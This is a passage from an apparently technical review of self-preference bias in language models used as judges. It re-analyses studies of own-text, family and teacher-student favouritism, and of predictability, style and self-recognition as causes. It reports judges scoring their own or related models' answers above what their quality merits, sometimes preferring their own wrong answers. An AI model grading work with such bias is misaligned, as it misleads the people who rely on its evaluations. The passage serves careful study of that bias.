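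The human baseline is fairly weak. In the 2024 version, research assistants made the choices, and they could answer "no preference", which models could not. Laurito and colleagues counted those answers in the total, which lowers the human figure. Excluding them raises the share choosing GPT-3.5's product descriptions from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' share. The gap is much smaller for paper abstracts. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time (65% without the "no preference" answers), and seven of the eight model judges in that version chose them 70% to 82% of the time. The evidence that models have a preference people don't share is therefore good for products but inconclusive for papers, where GPT-4 may just write better abstracts.

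### Testing the diagonal

Because the same five models wrote and judged, the *PNAS* data form three tables like the invented one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt them from 21,828 valid trials in the public repository and fitted a two-way model:

share choosing the model's text = μ + a + b + γ·own + e

Here μ is the overall level, a is the author's effect on every judge, b is the judge's general lean towards model-written text, and e is the remaining noise. "Own" is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the own-text effect. In a complete table, this γ equals the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells. These are the estimates in percentages and percentage points:

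| Texts | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | γ (95% interval) | Exact p | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 | +1.3 (−2.6 to 5.3) | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| Papers | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) | 0.74 | 4.6 |
| Films | 67.4 | 62.0 | +5.4 (−1.3 to 12.1) | 0.07 | 8.5 |
| All three | | | +1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) | 0.14 | 3.4 |

The p-values come from an exact permutation test. If authorship makes no difference beyond the row and column effects, it shouldn't matter which judge counts as "self" for which author. The test computes γ for all 120 ways of matching the five judges with the five authors, and p is the share of matchings that give at least the observed value. For the pooled data, 17 of the 120 do, so p is 0.14.

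The last column gives the smallest true effect that the design would detect four times out of five. For the pooled data it is 3.4 points (0.034 as a share), which is larger than the estimate of 1.9 (0.019), so the design could miss an own-text effect of 2 or 3 points. It would have detected an effect of 5 points 97% of the time, and even that is much smaller than the differences between authors in these data, which span 18 to 26 points within a table.

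A regression on single trials overstates the evidence for self-preference. Żatuchin's logistic regression, with terms for the item, the author and the judge, gave a pooled own-text effect of +0.135 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.034, which looks highly significant. But that standard error is based on thousands of trials, while each table has only five cells in which a model judges itself. Each pairing of judge and author has its own quirks, which more trials in the same cell don't average out. The cells vary about four times as much as random sampling of trials would predict, and on films more than seven times as much.

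One of those quirks is in the film data, where the repository holds three runs of GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's summaries. The share choosing GPT-4's text was 54%, 66% and 70%, while invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142. Films also account for more than half of all trials, so the trial-level estimate depends heavily on the noisiest of the three tables.

For the same reason, adding models improves a study more than adding trials. Żatuchin calculates that five models with 200 trials per cell would detect a 5-point effect 66% of the time. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell would raise that to 85%, while using eight models with the original 200 trials would raise it to 86%.

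Presentation order can badly distort individual results. Llama 3.1 70B's choice depended on the order for 72% of its own product descriptions but only 26% of other models'. Showing both orders turns those cases into even splits, which lowered the share for its own text from 83% to 63% and made the model appear to disfavour its own writing by almost 20 points. With the order-driven items removed, it favoured its own writing by 1.9 points. Across the four rows where the records allow this check, removing those items left the average difference between own and other text unchanged.

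All five models date from before 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and whether models share the same tastes affects its business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the numbers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect in newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges showed this effect. That is equivalent to beating 1.22 more of seven rivals, or about 17 percentage points of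 win rate. General leniency can't explain the effect, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Laurito and colleagues' judges compared a model's text with a human's, while Ansari and colleagues' judges compared models' answers with one another. The studies also differed in models, subject and text length. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Ansari and colleagues also include the judge's sibling among the "other judges", so if siblings favour each other's answers, 1.22 positions is an underestimate of the gap between a judge and unrelated judges.

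### Favour for relatives

In the *PNAS* tables, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only models from the same developer, and they chose each other's texts slightly less often than the row and column effects predict. Each table has only two cells for this pair, so this is hardly evidence for or against favour for related models.

Żatuchin applied the same test to a table from *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues. Like the invented table, it covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each model answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model, and the table records its bias towards the model-written passage. The own-text effect was +0.148, much larger than in the *PNAS* data, with p = 1/24, the lowest value possible with four models. But the bias towards passages by a related model was nearly as high as the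 bias towards a model's own. With a family term added to the statistical model, the own-text effect was +0.203 and the family effect was +0.163. A model's own passage also repeats information the model already contains, so the effect may come more from agreement with that information than from authorship.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) was designed specifically to test for family effects, and no judge in it assessed its own output. For each of 194 prompts, judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Each comparison gives one point of support to the preferred answer, or half a point to each answer if the two orders disagree. Every judge therefore gives the same total support, so comparing down a column is enough to isolate the family effect. The table shows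 average support in percent and differences in percentage points. Its last column follows from the second because each judge's four averages add up to 200.

| Author family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference down the column | Difference along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +8.4 | +5.7 |
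| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +3.4 | +5.6 |

The difference along the row compares the judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. It mostly reflects how good the family's answers are, and across the families it correlates at 0.95 with a measure of their overall strength. It makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, although both judges favour their relatives more than other judges do, and by exactly the same amount. The average difference down the columns is 6.7 points.

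In a regression, the family effect is about 0.3 in log-odds, roughly the size of a substantial feature weight. Controls for length, overall strength and broad similarity of style didn't reduce it. Nor did adding the human verdict on pairs where two annotators agreed, which moved the estimate from 0.370 to 0.382. But text by related models was more predictable to the judge, and controlling for predictability lowered the estimate from 0.299 to 0.116. This is a correlation, since whatever makes a related model's text predictable could also be what leads the judge to prefer it.

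The true effect may be larger than 6.7 points, because the judges changed their verdict when the order changed in 55.4% of pairs, and those pairs count as even splits. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average difference was 21.1 points, but judges that were more consistent, such as Qwen, are overrepresented in that subset. Without Qwen as a judge, the main estimate falls to 3.7 points.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill in one missing term in each of 3,800 medical flashcards, which left little room for style. Nine models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Bias here is a judge's mark minus the average mark that judges from other families gave the same answer. Four of the five models favoured their own answers, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while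 Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points less favourably. Six judges marked answers from another model in their own family, and five of them favoured those answers, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marked Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points lower than judges from other families did.

Comparing marks for the same answer removes differences in quality, but not the judge's general leniency. In the invented table, this comparison gives 14 points for Oak 1 but 18 for Oak 2, only because Oak 2 gives everyone's text higher marks. A lenient judge in this study would seem to favour itself and its siblings even if it treated all authors alike. Subtracting the gap between its marks and outsiders' marks on unrelated models' answers would correct for this. Shared mistakes could also make a judge seem to favour its siblings, since two models trained on similar data may both treat the same wrong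 term as correct. Philipp and colleagues also collected marks from ten physicians, but the bias measure doesn't use them.

### Models trained on the judge's text

Two models can be related without sharing a family name, because developers often train new models on text from another company's model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other.

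The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from the two teachers, averaged over both students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students gave the same pattern, with 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every large score involves Gemini, so these results don't show that judges in general favour their own students. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's, in which case neither would favour its own student much over the other's.

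Other tests with Mistral students varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher. When the teacher was a model trained on the judge's text, the score was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a model closely related to the teacher, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for older related models such as GPT-3.5-turbo. The older models are also weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would lower the score even if the favour were the same.

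The favour seems to depend partly on style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also mixed the teacher's answers with human-written ones and with answers from other models, and the score rose with the teacher's share, without a clear threshold. This complicates a family term in a regression, which needs a label for which models are related. Relatedness is a matter of degree, and most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

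### Agreement that surface features don't explain

Shared taste would be easier to handle if a few measurable features explained it. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, looked for such features in a related task, choosing a document's most important sentences. They compared the choices of 18 models on 120 web documents with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes. Their agreement score is the share of chosen sentences that two parties have in common, minus the share expected from the sentences' position and length. The median score was 0.093 for pairs of models and 0.040 for pairs of readers. On a typical document, where each party chooses 14 of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common and two readers had 4.1.

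Nakayashiki and Watanabe then compared the sentences that only models chose with those that only readers chose, on 11 surface features such as first-person wording and definitional verbs. After they controlled for position and length, two features differed slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the 11 tests. So the models agreed on something these features didn't capture.

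The comparison slightly favours the models. They were given an instruction and the readers were not, and the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Selecting the models' choices at random too halved the gap between the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 pair and pairs of readers, from 0.163 to 0.082. Picking sentences is also a different task from judging answers. But if judges' tastes are similarly hard to measure, adding more surface features to a regression will leave part of the shared preference unexplained, and that part will still be attributed to the authors whose answers happen to suit it.

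Some researchers deal with self-preference by removing the judge's own answers from the candidate pool. In the invented table, this would delete only the diagonal. Oak 1 would still choose Oak 2's text 69% of the time and Elm 1's 55%. Of that 14-point gap, 10 points come from a preference that all four judges share and 4 from Oak 1's favour for a related model. If Oak 2 also writes longer answers than Elm 1, a regression without terms for which model wrote each answer could attribute all 14 points to a preference for longer answers.

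## Why a judge might favour its own text: predictability, style and self-recognition

Removing a judge's own answers from the candidate pool is enough to remove the effect of self-preference only if the preference does not extend to other models' answers. Whether it does, and how it affects the fitted weights, depends on its cause. A judge might favour text that it finds predictable, that has a certain style, that it recognises as its own, or that it agrees with. These explanations are hard to separate because a model's own answer can have all four properties. Their predictions differ most clearly for an answer that another model wrote but that sounds like the judge.

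| What the judge favours | How it should treat another author's familiar-sounding answer |
|---|---|
| Predictable text | Favour it as much as its own, if it is equally predictable |
| A certain style | Favour it if it has that style, even if its wording is unpredictable |
| Text it recognises as its own | Favour it only if it mistakes the answer for its own |
| Text it agrees with | Favour it only if it reaches the judge's own conclusion |

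Roytburg and colleagues re-ran three of the studies described below and found smaller effects, so there may be less self-preference to explain than the original experiments suggest.

### Predictability

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. It can also read a text that already exists and calculate how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. For an answer of N tokens,

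perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all N tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If a rare synonym with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

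A model's own text tends to be predictable to it because it generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether this explains self-preference, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on two models' answers to the same question. Eight of the models in that dataset served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13B, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders.

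Their measure of self-preference uses the pairs that include one of the judge's own answers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the rival answer | people prefer that one)

A value of 0 means that the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. GPT-4 had the highest bias, 0.52. It agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer (94.5%), but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the rival's (42.4%). Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive values. The values for oasst-pythia, dolly and stablelm were slightly negative.

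The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its self-preference by a lot. Across these 2,238 pairs, GPT-4 picked its own answer 89.9% of the time and people picked it 87.6% of the time, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The measure is very sensitive to mistakes in the human votes. For example, suppose a perfect judge's own answers are better in 90% of pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. The judge would agree with 98.8% of the votes for its own answers but only 50% of the votes for the rival's, because half of those votes are mistakes. Its measured bias would be 0.49, even though it has no self-preference.

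The analysis of perplexity doesn't depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose answer A in each group. Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia all favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, while dolly and stablelm showed no such clear pattern.

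Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges that leaned towards predictable text chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, so a judge would favour another author's text just as much if it were equally predictable. This fits the results of Awuni and colleagues, who found that the family effect shrank once they controlled for predictability.

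The evidence has a large gap, though, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. They could get its probabilities for the verdicts A and B, but not for the words it was reading. Providers of closed models often withhold these probabilities, so Pombal and colleagues could measure perplexity for only the nine open-weight judges among their twelve. A follow-up found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But the Chatbot Arena data had no human votes on answers by those models, so the follow-up couldn't compare their own text with text from other sources.

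A correlation with perplexity also has several possible explanations. Fluent, conventional text tends to be predictable, and so do answers that the judge believes to be correct. A judge that only rewards answers it believes would therefore seem to reward low perplexity. Comparing the judge with people controls for tastes they share, but not for beliefs that only the judge holds. Predictability also doesn't easily explain the result for oasst-pythia. Its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text, and it tended to favour predictable text, but its measured self-preference was below zero. The negative score may come from the measure itself, since errors in the human votes push a weak model's measured bias below zero.

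Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability explains self-preference in their rubric data. They recalculated the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, using only the quarter of all outputs that were most predictable to each judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems, but only 1.03 on the medical conversations. A judge's own outputs may be more predictable than the others even within that quarter, so predictability could still cause some of the remaining effect. Predictability probably explains part of self-preference, and perhaps most of it for some judges, but differences within the quarter seem unlikely to account for a ratio as high as 1.48.

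### Style

Style overlaps with predictability, but a judge could like headings or a cheerful tone in text whose wording it would never have predicted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested the role of style by rewriting the answers. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested judges on maths, knowledge and code.)

Their measure is called the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. Write δ for the gap in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, in log-odds, and b for the judge's extra favour for its own answer. The score is

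DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate a gold judgment gives them. The gold judgment is the combined vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the gold judgment gave them 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 percentage points. On a sample of 100 pairs, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

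The DBG score depends on the competing answer as well as the judge. If b is 0.4 and the two answers are equally good, the score is 9.9 points. If the judge's answer is better by 2 in log-odds, the same b gives 3.6 points, because the judge's answer would win about 88% of the time anyway.

To change the style, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair, either in an "attractive" style or in a humorous one, and left DeepSeek-V3 out of the gold judgment. These are the DBG scores in percentage points:

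| Judge | New style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

After rewriting, 39% of the original score remains for Llama-3.1-8B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may account for what remains.

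The large drop for Llama-3.1-8B is less convincing than it looks, because this is the raw model, before any training to follow instructions, and it may judge badly. The DBG score is the same kind of gap that Roytburg and colleagues analysed, so a judge that chooses at random scores 50% minus the share of its own answers that deserve to win. Suppose that 31.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers deserved to win before the rewriting and 42.8% did afterwards, because DeepSeek-V3 had polished them. A random judge's score would then fall from 18.7 to 7.2 points, exactly as in the table, without any change in the judge. Random judging may also explain why the smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scored 41.7 points against a 70B rival, while the 14B version scored 2.1.

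Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting changed the content. They converted answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the originals and the rewritten versions largely overlapped. But two answers can mean roughly the same thing and still differ in quality. This objection applies less to the Qwen judges, since both were trained to follow instructions, but their scores fell by only 0.8 and 2.5 points. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 2 points.

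Rewriting also changes more than style. When DeepSeek-V3 rephrases both answers, it removes the judge's own word choices, which probably makes the judge's answer less predictable to the judge and harder for it to recognise. The experiment supports the idea that the surface of the text matters, but it doesn't show which surface property is responsible.

Li and colleagues found that a judge's preference for models trained on its text roughly halved once the style was neutralised. This is better evidence, because the judge hadn't written any of the answers it compared. So a judge seems to favour another model's text for sounding like its own, at least when that model was trained on the judge's text.

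Training can also make two models more alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. When these models judged their own answers against each other's, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data scored 6.1 and 7.6. This fits an explanation based on style or predictability, because models that write alike have little distinctive text to favour. However, the shared training may also have given them the same criteria for a good answer.

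A final analysis measured how much attention each judge gave to the answers (attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens as it processes a text). Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version each gave their own answers more attention than the other model did. Showing that this difference causes self-preference would require an experiment that changes the attention and observes the verdict.

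### Self-recognition

Self-recognition can explain why a judge favours its own text only if the judge can tell its own text from other text and treats text better when it takes it for its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested both conditions on summaries of 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The summaries came from people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model saw its own summary next to another one and was asked, in separate prompts, which it had written and which it preferred.

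GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than chance overall, though Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones. When the models were shown one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it, GPT-4 almost always answered no, even for its own summaries, while the other two tended to answer yes regardless of who wrote it.

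GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries more strongly than human annotators did. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, its average preference for them was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's averages also include pairs with a human summary, and all three models favoured themselves most in such pairs.

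To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, then measured whether the models' self-preference changed. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows some results for GPT-3.5 after training and testing on CNN/DailyMail. Both scores are averages of the model's confidence, and 0.5 is chance.

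| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Picks its own summary when asked which it wrote | Picks its own summary when asked which it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| The more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Training on recognition raised both scores to almost 1, and the effect carried over to the other dataset, where they reached 0.76 and 0.79. Panickssery and colleagues plot recognition against self-preference for all the models together. The points lie close to a straight line, and they treat this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference.

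The control rows suggest a simpler explanation. A copy of GPT-3.5 that has learned to pick the longer summary seems to pick it whether the question is about authorship or preference. All the prompts have the same layout and ask for a 1 or a 2, so the training may have taught the model to pick one kind of summary and largely ignore the question. In that case, the two scores would rise and fall together whatever the model had learned, even if recognition had no effect on preference. An early version of the paper gives a partial reply, arguing that if a model recognises its own text by its length, then length is part of how recognition works and not a rival explanation. That is a fair point about cues, but it doesn't address the possibility that the model is ignoring the question.

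The results for Llama 2 are also less clear. The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% recognition accuracy after training on 500 examples. But in its full table of results, Llama 2's recognition score is 0.454 on XSUM and 0.592 on CNN/DailyMail after training on 500 examples from the dataset being tested.

Even without extra training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote a summary correlated with its preference for that summary, at 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation). Panickssery and colleagues say their controls can't show that recognising a particular text leads a model to prefer it.

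The causation could also run the other way, with a model claiming a text as its own because it prefers it. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to invent "security questions" whose answers would help a model identify itself. All the models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or company, the researchers had each model pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates.

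Some models did better than chance and some did worse. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't recognise its own answers would be right about half the time. Weaker models seemed to be picking the answer they judged best and identifying it as their own. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

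This would produce a correlation between measured recognition and self-preference even if the judges didn't really recognise their own text. It also fits a detail of the experiment on news summaries, where the weaker models struggled to tell their own summaries from those of stronger models.

Davidson and colleagues did find some self-recognition that a preference for better answers can't easily explain. Llama 3 70B often opens by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often opens with a mild refusal. On answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B picked its own 80% of the time when there was an opening compliment and 88% when there was a refusal. With neither, it still picked its own 67% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 62% of the time. But both are strong models, so a preference for better answers could explain these last two figures.

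Length can also help a model recognise its own text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from other models' text in three of four datasets. Equalising the lengths removed or badly weakened this ability, although the model could still tell its text from human writing. Apparent self-recognition may therefore partly be a habit of choosing text of a certain length, which is one of the features researchers most often include in a regression.

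Newer models don't seem to be better at recognising themselves. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

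The models named GPT or Claude models in 97.7% of their guesses about the long texts, though these two families had written only 40% of them. Their written reasoning often linked good writing with the same two families. If judges favoured text according to who they thought had written it, most would therefore favour GPT and Claude rather than themselves.

Bai and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, which makes their result weaker evidence against recognition in pairwise judging. A model may detect a difference between two texts but still claim neither as its own unless it is very confident. GPT-5 reasoned in one case that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GPT-4 behaved this way with the news summaries, denying that it wrote nearly all of them when it saw them singly but doing well with pairs. A better test would compare how confident a model is that it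 wrote its own texts with how confident it is that it wrote others', regardless of how confident it must be before claiming one.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way recognition could work. It found that models can check whether a text matches what they intended to write, using traces of that intention in their activations. An LLM judge usually reads its old answer in a new prompt, where those traces no longer exist, so this mechanism probably doesn't help it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews earlier work that found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that makes the model claim or deny having written a text. A more direct test of a causal link between recognition and self-preference would be to change the activations along this direction while the model judges its own answers, and see whether its preference changes too.

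### What happens when a label names the author

If the prompt labels each text with its source, the judge doesn't have to recognise its own, so researchers can test the second condition alone. Panickssery and colleagues added these labels to summaries and then swapped them. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference only from 0.94 to 0.89. The swap made almost no difference to Llama 2 on either dataset.

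These labels contain model names, so a judge that follows the label "GPT-4" may be relying on GPT-4's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using labels without names. They also removed the judges' own writing from the experiment by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 single sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

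Every model chose from the same sentences, so no selection had a writing style of its own, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, by up to 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. Most of this difference arose because some models made better selections, which other judges also scored highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that accounts for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The average own-text effect in this regression was +0.003 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). When the regression allowed each judge its own effect, the effects differed widely between judges.

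In the second experiment, each judge scored selections of matched quality labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. The difference ranged from 0.29 to 0.57 points across the four qualities, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Scores given without labels fell between the two.

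So judges do treat work better when they believe it is their own, and the second condition holds. But ordinary judging has no label, so the judge has to work out the authorship for itself. Without a label, the ten judges didn't score their own selections higher on average, even though the selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to tell apart. This also counts a little against agreement as an explanation, because each model had picked the 20 sentences it considered most useful for a story. The result may be different for text that a judge wrote itself, which offers many more cues to authorship.

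### Small edits and paraphrases

The best way to separate the mechanisms is to change one property of an answer at a time. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each picked an option and explained its choice. The models then judged pairs of these answers in which exactly one answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

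In those cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they claimed as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. This is ambiguous in the same way as before, since a judge may claim whichever answer it believes. The edits are more informative. When another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, the judges recognised their own answers less often and picked the other model's correct answer more often.

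The synonyms might also have made the explanations worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. The edits affected those judges much less, and human raters rated the original and edited versions equal in quality on 500 examples. This is strong evidence that wording affects how a judge treats its own answer in particular. Similar style edits to code, which didn't change what the code did, also lowered self-recognition and made the judges more accurate.

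The experiment can't separate the effect of recognition from that of predictability, though, because replacing words with synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it. If two tokens in a 100-token explanation fall in probability from 0.25 to 0.001, the perplexity of the whole explanation rises by about 12%. A judge that favours predictable text would favour the explanation less, even if it had never recognised the original as its own.

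The next edit helps to separate the two. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so both answers were in the judge's own words. If the judge favoured predictable text or its own style, this should have helped the rival and reduced self-preference. Instead, recognition and self-preference both rose. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the wording is the same, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, an effect they call shared belief.

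That would explain why the judge still prefers its own wrong answer, but doesn't fully explain why the preference grew. One possibility is that differences in style had distracted the judge from the disagreement. Another is that a judge makes a weaker case for an option it believes is wrong, so the paraphrase damaged the rival's answer. Showing the paraphrased answers to judges that hadn't written either one, as Mahbub and Feng did with the synonyms, could settle this.

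They also tested wording against belief. The judge saw its own wrong option with an explanation in the rival's style, and the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written. The three larger models became more likely to pick the correct option, so the familiar explanation outweighed their original choice. The two smaller models stuck to their original option more often. For the larger judges, then, another model's conclusion is more likely to be chosen when it is explained in the judge's own words, as the predictability and style accounts both predict. But the judge may also have written a better explanation for the correct option, since it is easier to argue well for something true.

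The experiments best support a mixture of familiar wording and agreement. The case for self-recognition is weaker, because judges respond to a label naming the author but mostly fail to identify their own text without one. The best recent evidence for self-recognition comes from Pombal and colleagues, who asked each judge whether it had written each output and then split the judge's own outputs by its answer. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs where the judge answered yes, higher than for those where it answered no. But a judge may also answer yes for code that it assesses as correct, and if that assessment is wrong, it will wrongly pass the code.

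## How favour for an author ends up in the weights of features

Authorship is a confounder when a judge favours an author whose answers differ from other authors' answers in the measured features. If the regression leaves authorship out, the fitted feature weights include some of that author's advantage. This is omitted-variable bias, and a few lines of algebra give its size for a simple model of the judge.

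### The formula

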